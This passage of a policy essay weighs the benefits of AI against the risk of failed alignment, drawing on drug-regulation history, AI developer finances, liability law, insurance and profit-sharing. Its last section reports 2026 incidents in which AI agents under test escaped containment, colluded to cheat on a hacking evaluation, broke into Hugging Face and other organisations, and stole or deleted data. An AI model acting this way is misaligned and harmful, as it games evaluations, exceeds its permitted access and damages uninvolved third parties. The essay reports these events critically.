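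But the new default applies to all diseases, and dying cancer patients may gain little from it because single trials already supported most cancer drug approvals. Former FDA officials interviewed for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) were concerned about how the agency developed and announced the policy. A less noticed change is closer to what Isakov and colleagues want. Draft guidance from January 2026 would let companies define a trial's success by weighing benefits against risks, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

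### Thalidomide and AIDS

Thalidomide, a sedative, did more than any other drug to make regulators cautious. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide, by the usual estimate. Many of them died in infancy.

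Few of the children harmed by thalidomide were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing to approve the drug without better safety data from the manufacturer. Her early doubts concerned nerve damage in adults, so her caution protected children from a danger she had not yet identified. This is a reason to ask for evidence even when nobody can name the likely failure. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

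Thalidomide also shows that the acceptable risk of a drug depends on the disease it treats. Morning sickness is rarely life-threatening, so treating it did not justify the risk of birth defects. But the FDA approved the same drug, with strict precautions against pregnancy, for a painful complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006.

In the 1980s, slow access to new drugs threatened people with AIDS, who were dying within a few years. The FDA's rules had been written to guard against harmful drugs like thalidomide. The first AIDS drug, AZT, won approval in March 1987 after a trial in which 19 of 137 patients on placebo died, compared with 1 of 145 on the drug. That month activists in New York founded ACT UP, which demanded faster access to other experimental drugs. In October 1988 more than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters, and later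 that month the agency issued rules to speed up treatments for life-threatening diseases.

From 1989, patients who could not join a trial could obtain some unapproved drugs. More than 20,000 people took one of them, ddI, before the FDA approved it in 1991. In 1992, the agency began approving drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, while companies continued to test whether patients lived longer.

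Earlier access helped patients less than they had hoped. In 1993 the Concorde trial, with about 1,750 participants who had HIV but no symptoms, found that starting AZT early did not improve survival over three years. Some activists came to want more evidence before drugs were approved. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush approval of a new drug, saquinavir, before a larger trial had shown what it did for patients. The desperately ill had good reason to accept more risk, as Bostrom's argument about the old and the sick would predict, but they also needed to know which drugs worked.

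AIDS deaths fell sharply only when doctors began combining three drugs in 1996. By then the FDA was causing little delay, and it approved indinavir, one of the new drugs, in 42 days. The main reason people were still dying in 1994 and 1995 was that no one had yet developed an effective treatment.

### After a treatment exists

In the United States, the death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. Most people with the virus lived in sub-Saharan Africa. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), about 2% of those who needed treatment there were receiving it at the end of 2003, and 17% two years later. Worldwide, AIDS deaths did not peak until 2004, eight years after combination antiretroviral therapy was introduced.

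Price accounts for much of the delay in getting HIV drugs to the poor. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient until the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350 in February 2001. Large-scale funding took longer. Governments set up the Global Fund in 2002, and the United States announced its own programme in 2003. Politics added to the delay in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 lives were lost between 2000 and 2005 because his government was slow to provide the drugs.

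If scientists had discovered the combination a year later, American patients would have lost that whole year. African patients might have lost less, because when they were treated depended heavily on Cipla's price and on foreign aid, which might have come at about the same time anyway. Even a full extra year would have been short compared with the seven or more they spent waiting for a treatment that other people already had.

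Covid-19 vaccines moved much faster at every stage. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. Testing and production took most of the year, and on 8 December Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial. Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, only 11 weeks later. But by the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

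Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that if every low-income country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, the vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths there. The shortfall in vaccines probably caused fewer deaths per missing dose than the shortage of HIV drugs did, because poor countries have young populations and Covid-19 mostly killed old people.

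People in rich countries also go without existing treatments. Modern drugs cure about 95% of hepatitis C patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to evidence linked in the notes to *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026).

The poor lose when a treatment is discovered late, but in these cases they lost more because it was slow to reach them once it existed. An AI system that made medicines cheaper to manufacture, or helped health workers reach more patients, might shorten that delay, but one that only discovered new medicines would not.

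### The case against slowing AI

In *The costs of caution* (2023), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues candidly that delaying AI would mean deaths it could have prevented. She was answering a man who had asked supporters of an AI moratorium to think of the terminally ill. Sufficiently advanced medicine, she writes, could in some sense prevent nearly all deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions, each better than the best human. She concludes that anyone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should think there is a good chance of one within years of such a system being built.

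Piper nevertheless wants AI to slow down. Her grandparents were in their nineties when she wrote, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years, but she judged the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high. One reader, who had thought about the question while his wife was dying, came to the same conclusion.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that was then fatal about half the time. Within about four years, a new treatment had raised the cure rate to roughly 95%. A short delay in inventing a treatment can therefore decide whether a patient lives. But nobody had held this treatment back, and the story doesn't show that faster AI would have helped. Emilia Javorsky, a physician whose father died of cancer, has looked at how treatment has changed since his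 death. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, she challenges the idea that slowing AI means letting patients die.

One reader of *The costs of caution* objected that most of the wait for Covid-19 vaccines went to human trials, manufacturing and distribution. Another replied that a few years of trials would hardly matter if AI brought a cure forward from 2200 to 2040.

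If trials can begin only after AI discovers a cure, a year's delay in AI delays the cure by a year, however long the testing takes. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so a year's delay to a real cure would mean a great many deaths. But the delay may not matter if the cure also depends on something AI cannot speed up, such as decades of patient records. If those records will not be complete until 2045, it makes no difference whether the AI arrives in 2035 or 2036.

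### A patient who wants AI to slow down

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks it mostly is not. Amodei, once her mentor, predicted in 2024 that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%. She had reason to hope he was right, because she carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Her mother, who has it too, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35, and surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before The Atlantic published her essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, in June 2026.

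She argues that AI does best where it can generate endless data and check its results immediately. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and a computer can often check code or a proof. Cancer data, by contrast, are limited and come from slow experiments and trials, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. Researchers also haven't made full use of the tools they have. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, has not yet transformed drug development.

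Other researchers broadly agree about the obstacles. In Fortune (2025), the cancer researcher Trey Ideker predicted that by 2030 doctors would be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment, but he doubted that AI would by then be designing new drugs in real time for tumours that resist all existing treatments. He most wanted policymakers to connect AI projects to the hospitals and laboratories that produce the data. Piper has also become more doubtful. Demsas reports that by June 2026 Piper thought language models were good at tasks with verifiable results, and that curing cancer involves many tasks without them.

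Greka (2026) is more hopeful in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*. She says the main constraint on drug development is finding the right target, the part of a cell's machinery that a drug should act on, and she expects AI to help by predicting how cells respond to disease. If she is right, better AI would remove one of the obstacles Pierson describes, though companies would still have to test the resulting drugs in people.

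Pierson's essay does not show that her interests favour delay. She says she would cheer for more powerful AI systems if curing cancer were their only effect, so her conclusion also rests on the dangers of those systems. A 35-year-old woman at high risk of cancer can also wait longer than a woman whose cancer has already spread. Less than three months after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, part of the generation of models that Pierson had hoped would disappoint. A more capable model is a reason to expect faster research, but it does not supply the missing patient data.

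### What AI had done for patients

Trial results so far are encouraging but modest. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of drugs discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is better than the industry's usual rate. Of the few that had reached the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is roughly normal.

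The best-known example is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. The result is promising, but the trial was very small, with fewer than 20 patients on that dose. Other candidates failed, including one that the AI drug company Recursion abandoned in 2025 when an early sign of benefit did not last.

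The drug zasocitinib had gone further by the end of 2025, with good results in large final-stage trials. It treats psoriasis, a skin disease that can be miserable but rarely kills. Its designers relied heavily on computer simulations of physics, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. At that point, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from the start. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that Amodei conceded in 2026 that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

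Patients have already benefited from narrower AI systems, which don't require superintelligence. The notes to Demsas's article cite a trial in which AI-assisted breast screening led to 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that companies could also stop building stronger general models while researchers kept using the existing ones.

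Medical uses of AI are not completely separate from dangerous ones. One reader of *The costs of caution* warned that an AI as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would be extremely dangerous in its own right. Pierson describes how Anthropic, fearing that people would use its Fable 5 model to develop biological weapons, at first stopped it from answering most basic questions about biology. That made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Better safeguards would have helped cancer researchers sooner than a faster release did.

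### Where drugs and AI differ

A drug or an operation mostly endangers the patient who receives it, but a failed alignment solution could also kill people who never agreed to rely on it. One reader, commenting on *The costs of caution*, compares AI to a plane that everyone is forced to board and that may crash or may land in a utopia.

In the drug model, a useless drug for pancreatic cancer harms only the patients who take it, and approving it is about a tenth as bad as withholding a good drug. Suppose instead that approving the useless drug exposed everyone in the United States to the same average side effects. There were about 309 million Americans in 2010, and about 23,000 of them had the disease, so a wrong approval would then be more than 1,300 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The patients would still want the drug, but no regulator could approve it on their preferences alone. The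 comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because a successful launch might also benefit nearly everyone, including people who are healthy now.

Thalidomide is closer than most drugs to the decision to accept an AI alignment solution. Mothers chose to take it without knowing the danger, and it did its worst damage to children who had no say. But Grünenthal could withdraw it, and the next generation was safe. Regulators can accept a high error rate in drugs for deadly diseases because each mistake does limited harm and they can correct it. They also make many such decisions, so the good drugs they approve can make up for the bad ones. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to withdraw it, and no later success could make up for the loss.

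## Who profits from early acceptance and who would pay for failure

Grünenthal sold thalidomide for four years before withdrawing it. In 1970 the company agreed to pay 100 million Deutschmarks to German victims, but the money had run out by 1997, and taxpayers have funded most of the victims' pensions since. AI developers would also earn revenue from accepting an alignment solution before anyone knew whether it worked, and other people might have to pay for most of the damage if it failed.

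People usually claim that developers and early users take the gains from early acceptance. Current sales show who gets paid first, but they are imperfect evidence for this claim. Customers mostly buy help with writing, coding and research, and a system far more capable than people might make money quite differently.

### What developers earn

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to check, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which puts the third quarter at about $17 billion. US rules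 require an independent audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not of part-year figures.

OpenAI publishes less. In March 2026 it said it was earning $2 billion a month, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. A later Interfax-Ukraine report, *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, puts third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion. In September, Axios had cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A $10 billion quarter amounts to $40 billion a year, so the higher figure is hard to believe unless sales jumped in September or the two figures cover different things.

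Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at many times their revenue. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97 on the first day. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion, according to a source cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* also gives a valuation for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

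| Figure | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.6bn | Annual accounts, which an auditor must check |
| Anthropic revenue, January–September 2026 | $33.2bn | Company-stated |
| Anthropic value, 19 November 2026 | About $1.75tn | Worked out from the closing share price |
| OpenAI revenue, March 2026 | $2bn a month | Company-stated |
| OpenAI revenue, July–September 2026 | About $10bn | Press report, source not named |
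| OpenAI value, November 2026 | $1.25tn | Reported from unnamed sources |
| SpaceX value, June 2026 | $1.77tn | Share sale price; includes rockets and satellites |

High revenue has not yet brought high profits. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, though the Kenyan news site Kahawatungu, in *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. The company's net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly from an accounting charge caused by the rise in its own value. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

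Much of the cash has gone to suppliers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half, about 55% of its revenue, and Kahawatungu counts roughly $637 billion in contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. Founders, employees and early investors have gained mainly because their shares have risen in value. That value depends on profits that do not yet exist, but shareholders who sell early keep the money whatever happens later.

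### Who the early users are

Most early users pay nothing. OpenAI has told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, so more than a billion use it for free. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. People earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning under $50,000.

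The gap between countries is also wide. *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 14% in the rest of the world. Microsoft put the United States at 28%, but American researchers who surveyed adults directly found that 56% used it by late 2025. The methods differ too much to combine the two figures, but by either estimate many Americans did not use generative AI.

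Big companies are well ahead of small ones in using AI. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The share of all American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and other economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity appeared small so far.

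Economists disagree about how widely the gains from AI have spread. Paul Krugman has written that hardly any reach regular Americans. Noah Smith replies in Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that Krugman overlooks construction jobs, tax revenue and the tools' value to their users. Stock prices give Smith some support. Yellowstone Public Radio's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes a study in which Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu compared share prices with total AI use. They found that investors expected companies in many industries to benefit, but those gains would still favour people who own shares.

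### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with profits and prices. If companies had kept the gains from better technology, their profits would have grown much faster and prices would have fallen less. He estimated that an innovator keeps about 7% of the gain at first, then loses about a fifth of that remaining share each year to imitation and competition.

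Early evidence from AI points the same way. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50. Across about 115 million users, that is $172 billion a year in value beyond what people pay. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, put it at $183 billion by July, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

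Answers varied widely around the average. Half of users said they would give up their chatbots for about $11, while 12% said they would refuse even $500. The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up. The question was about losing every AI tool at once, and having all of them is worth far more to a user than having any one company's product.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2 billion, which would mean that sellers received less than 8% of the combined value. But the revenue figure comes from a July 2025 forecast, and by March 2026 OpenAI's consumer business alone was taking in about that much a year, so the sellers' share is probably higher now. Nordhaus measured the share that sellers keep as profit, which may still be negative.

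Investors evidently do not expect Anthropic and OpenAI to continue to keep only 2% of the value they create. Together, the companies are worth about $3 trillion, which is roughly what investors think their future profits are worth today. If they kept only 2%, they would have to create $150 trillion in value, more than the whole world produces in a year. Investors may expect that, but more likely they expect the companies to keep a larger share, or they have overpaid.

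Whether Nordhaus's result carries over depends mostly on how quickly rivals can catch up. Egan and colleagues found that only 20–45% of subscribers stayed with a provider for a year and that many switched when a new model came out. They expect consumers to keep most of the value unless one provider moves well ahead in quality. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found open-source models selling for 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. But *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that the models differ enough for providers to keep some control over prices.

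An alignment solution could produce the quality gap that Egan and colleagues treat as an exception. If only one developer had a solution that customers and regulators trusted, its rivals could not sell very capable systems. The developer might also stop selling access to its system and use it to design drugs or write software. Even then, it would probably not keep all the gains. In the textbook case, where a monopolist charges everyone the same price and demand falls steadily as the price rises, the monopolist takes two-thirds of the gains from trade and customers get the rest.

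Developers probably capture less of the total benefit than everyone else does, but far more per person. Suppose a launch brings its developer $100 billion and everyone else $400 billion. The $400 billion would come to $50 each if divided equally among eight billion people. If 10,000 founders, employees and investors shared the $100 billion equally, they would get $10 million each.

### A loss that stops at the firm's own worth

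A company can't lose more than it has. If it causes $3 trillion of damage and is worth $1 trillion, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. Its shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. The law professor Steven Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem, and showed that it weakens a firm's reason to take care, because the firm doesn't pay for damage beyond what it is worth.

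Invented figures show how much this could matter. Success brings a firm $100 billion and everyone else $400 billion. Failure costs the world $100 trillion, of which the firm can lose at most $1.4 trillion. At a 1% risk of failure, the firm expects to gain

0.99 × $100bn − 0.01 × $1,400bn = $85bn,

while society as a whole, including the firm, expects

0.99 × $500bn − 0.01 × $100,000bn = −$505bn.

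| Risk of failure | Firm expects | Everyone else expects | Society as a whole expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$85bn | −$590bn | −$505bn |
| 0.1% | +$98.5bn | +$301bn | +$399.5bn |

At a risk of 0.1%, refusing to launch would be a mistake that forgoes about $400 billion, and three-quarters of that loss would fall on people outside the firm. A firm following its financial interest would never make this mistake, because it gains from launching at any risk below 6.7%, while society gains only if the risk is below 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 6.7%, the firm profits from a launch that makes everyone else worse off on average.

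These results depend on the dollar value assigned to a catastrophe. The example's loss of $100 trillion is less than one year of world output, so it might describe a disaster that people survived. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, the loss if everyone died would be more than 1,000 times larger, and society's break-even risk would fall to about one in 200,000. But success would also be worth more, since preventing all of the world's deaths for one day would be worth $2.2 trillion, over four times the whole gain in the example.

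The example also treats the firm as caring only about money. Its managers would die in a total catastrophe too, which may make them more careful, although a race can cancel that effect. After the share sale, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. To keep that promise, he will sometimes have to act against the incentive shown here.

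Victims could collect much less than the firm would lose, because most of a developer's $1.4 trillion value would be expected profits, which would vanish after a disaster. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before it raised another $79 billion from its share sale.

### Liability before and after a disaster

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. This can work well for moderate harms, because a large developer can pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz*, with authors whose books it had copied, was about a third of its 2025 revenue, and the company kept growing.

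In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that compensation would not be feasible in the scenarios that account for most of the expected harm. A lawsuit after a catastrophe would be nearly useless, so he wants courts to charge developers for the risk beforehand. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay the victim's losses plus punitive damages that reflect the disaster it risked.

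In the invented example, at a 0.1% risk of failure, the firm ignores an expected loss of $98.6 billion because it could never pay for the failure itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system first causes a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. To make the firm account for the whole risk, the court would have to award $98.6 billion ÷ 0.5, or about $197 billion, which the firm could perhaps pay. At a 1% risk, the award would have to be about $2 trillion, more than the firm is worth. The proposal therefore works least well for the most dangerous launches, unless the award is used to stop them.

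A law that corrected only for external costs could also delay acceptance too long. With a 0.1% risk of the $197 billion award, the firm would expect to lose about $100 million and would refuse a launch from which society expected to gain $400 billion, because it would pay for all of the harm but receive only a fifth of the benefit. If it kept 2%, as in Nordhaus's estimate, the highest risk it would accept would be about one-fiftieth of the highest risk society should accept.

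Weil also recognises that a developer might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the large danger untouched. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he answers that damages should depend on how closely the two risks are linked. A developer would pay heavily only if the cheapest way to prevent the near miss would also have made a catastrophe less likely. He concedes that this approach can't deter disasters that come without warning. He writes for the Institute for Law & AI that it also can't easily hold the leading company responsible for pushing its rivals to hurry.

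Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability acts directly on the gap between what developers gain and what others risk. His argument holds up well for harms that leave someone alive to sue. Preventing a disaster that came without a near miss would require a rule that applied before the launch.

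Current US law provides little of what Weil wants. Victims generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil would prefer strict liability, which applies even to careful people when their activity is unusually dangerous. His comparisons in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Punitive damages also face constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. A near miss that did $10 million of damage would support about $90 million in punitive damages, a tiny fraction of the $197 billion in the example. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, let alone people whom it merely endangered.

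Some newer laws help victims of ordinary accidents. Since January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing in court that they are not to blame because their AI acted autonomously. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and lets people recover compensation for death, injury and property damage without proving negligence. However, a company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and a developer whose alignment solution had failed in an unforeseen way would surely try that defence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

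None of these laws makes a developer pay for a catastrophe that did not happen. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, but the case was still pending in November 2026.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can change a developer's behaviour before anything goes wrong. If a company must buy cover before it launches a system, the insurer has a reason to inspect the system and charge more for a dangerous one. Weil has proposed insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave in February 2026. If the system causes harm, insurance pays victims even if the developer is bankrupt, but only up to the policy limit.

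In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act has governed liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. The shared fund gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety, which would be useful among AI developers. But the cap leaves the public carrying the largest risks, so the Act partly recreates the problem that insurance was meant to solve.

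AI developers would struggle to buy even $16 billion of cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk. Standard American policy wording that took effect in January 2026 lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI altogether. Insurers normally set prices from records of past accidents, but no such records exist for failed alignment solutions in very capable systems. They also rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

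California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to carry insurance. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount that would make no difference to the firm in the example.

### Sharing the gain

If developers cannot pay for a catastrophe afterwards, they could still share the profits when things go well. Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that everyone put at risk by the development of superintelligence should receive some of its benefits as compensation. Their argument is strongest for people who use no AI and own no shares, since they would otherwise bear the risk in return for only the indirect gains that reached them. Whether such a payment makes it permissible to impose the risk is a further moral question.

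Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. The promise costs little when such profits are unlikely, so companies may accept it now even if they would resist it later. Once a company signed, others could enforce the promise as a contract.

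Under one illustrative schedule in the proposal, a firm would owe nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. World output is around $120 trillion, so a firm with $100 billion in annual profit would owe nothing. A firm with $1 trillion would owe about $9 billion, or roughly one dollar for each person in the world. The clause would raise large sums only if AI profits grew to a size that no company has ever approached.

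Sharing the gains can also make developers slightly more careful, because they gain less by launching. If the firm in the example had to give away half of its $100 billion, it would launch at any risk below 3.4% instead of 6.7%, but 3.4% is still about seven times the risk society should accept. Sharing profits also couldn't compensate anyone after a total catastrophe, because there would be no profits and no survivors.

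Developers have made some voluntary commitments. When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%. New investors have since reduced that percentage, but even 20% of a $1.25 trillion company would be worth $250 billion. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic plans to give 5% of its shares to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". At the offer price, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. Both stakes could do a lot of good, but they differ from what Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want because the people at risk have no claim on the money, and those who run the funds can choose whom to help.

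Ordinary taxes are the only large-scale way the law requires companies to share their profits. The US federal government takes 21% of corporate profits, though companies can usually deduct earlier losses, and Anthropic and OpenAI have large ones. The tax goes mainly to the countries where companies report their profits. A farmer in Malawi would share the danger of an American AI launch but have no right to any of the US tax on the profits from it.

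## What the incidents of 2026 show about who is harmed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code or using websites. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and was relying on a sealed-off test environment to contain the models. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had broken into other companies during similar tests.

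The incidents show, on a small scale, who is harmed when a developer trusts a system with more than its safeguards support, although neither developer had claimed to have solved alignment and containment failed first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had reached was solutions to security challenges in five datasets.

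The agents were trying to cheat on their hacking test. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of this improved their scores, so the attack harmed Hugging Face without giving OpenAI a better test result.

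According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff worked around the clock to rebuild compromised machines and replace stolen credentials, and the company brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. The site had 18 million users by September, according to Fortune (2026). If one in a hundred of them spent five minutes on this, they lost 15,000 hours in total, which most estimates of the damage would probably leave out.

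OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face who was responsible until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had detected the intruders, removed them and published its disclosure without knowing whose they were. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI made the connection after a security alert on its own network led it to the stolen credentials.

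OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff looked into suspicious activity and advised that the test did not have to stop. Hugging Face had no part in the decision to continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led it to respond sooner.

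OpenAI helped with the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets security teams use its models for defence. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also asked for the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. He made these demands in public and was not suing, according to TechSpot, so OpenAI was free to refuse.

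Other outsiders had less bargaining power. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, using credentials already exposed on the internet. The agents routed traffic through one account and stored data in another. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners, so the account holders may have had to rely on those services to tell them.

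### Companies that had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations during tests built by an outside company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models had internet access that neither knew about.

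The victims had done nothing to make themselves targets. One had the same name as a fictional company in a test. Another, a security company that routinely scans newly published software, scanned a malicious package that Claude had put online. Claude found the third after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. None could have known beforehand that it was at risk, so none could have refused the risk or asked for payment to accept it.

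Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The earliest break-ins dated from April, so at least one organisation was not told for about three or four months. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Hugging Face, which has its own AI-based detection system, had caught its intruders within days. A smaller company may learn of an attack only if the developer looks for it and tells them.

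The damage looked worse in Anthropic's later assessment. According to the first account, Claude took credentials from the company with the unlucky name and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. According to the later one, Claude downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

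| Who was harmed | When | Customer of the developer? | Wait to be told | Help from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Not stated; OpenAI was *its* customer | 9 days | Joint investigation and use of OpenAI's models for defence |
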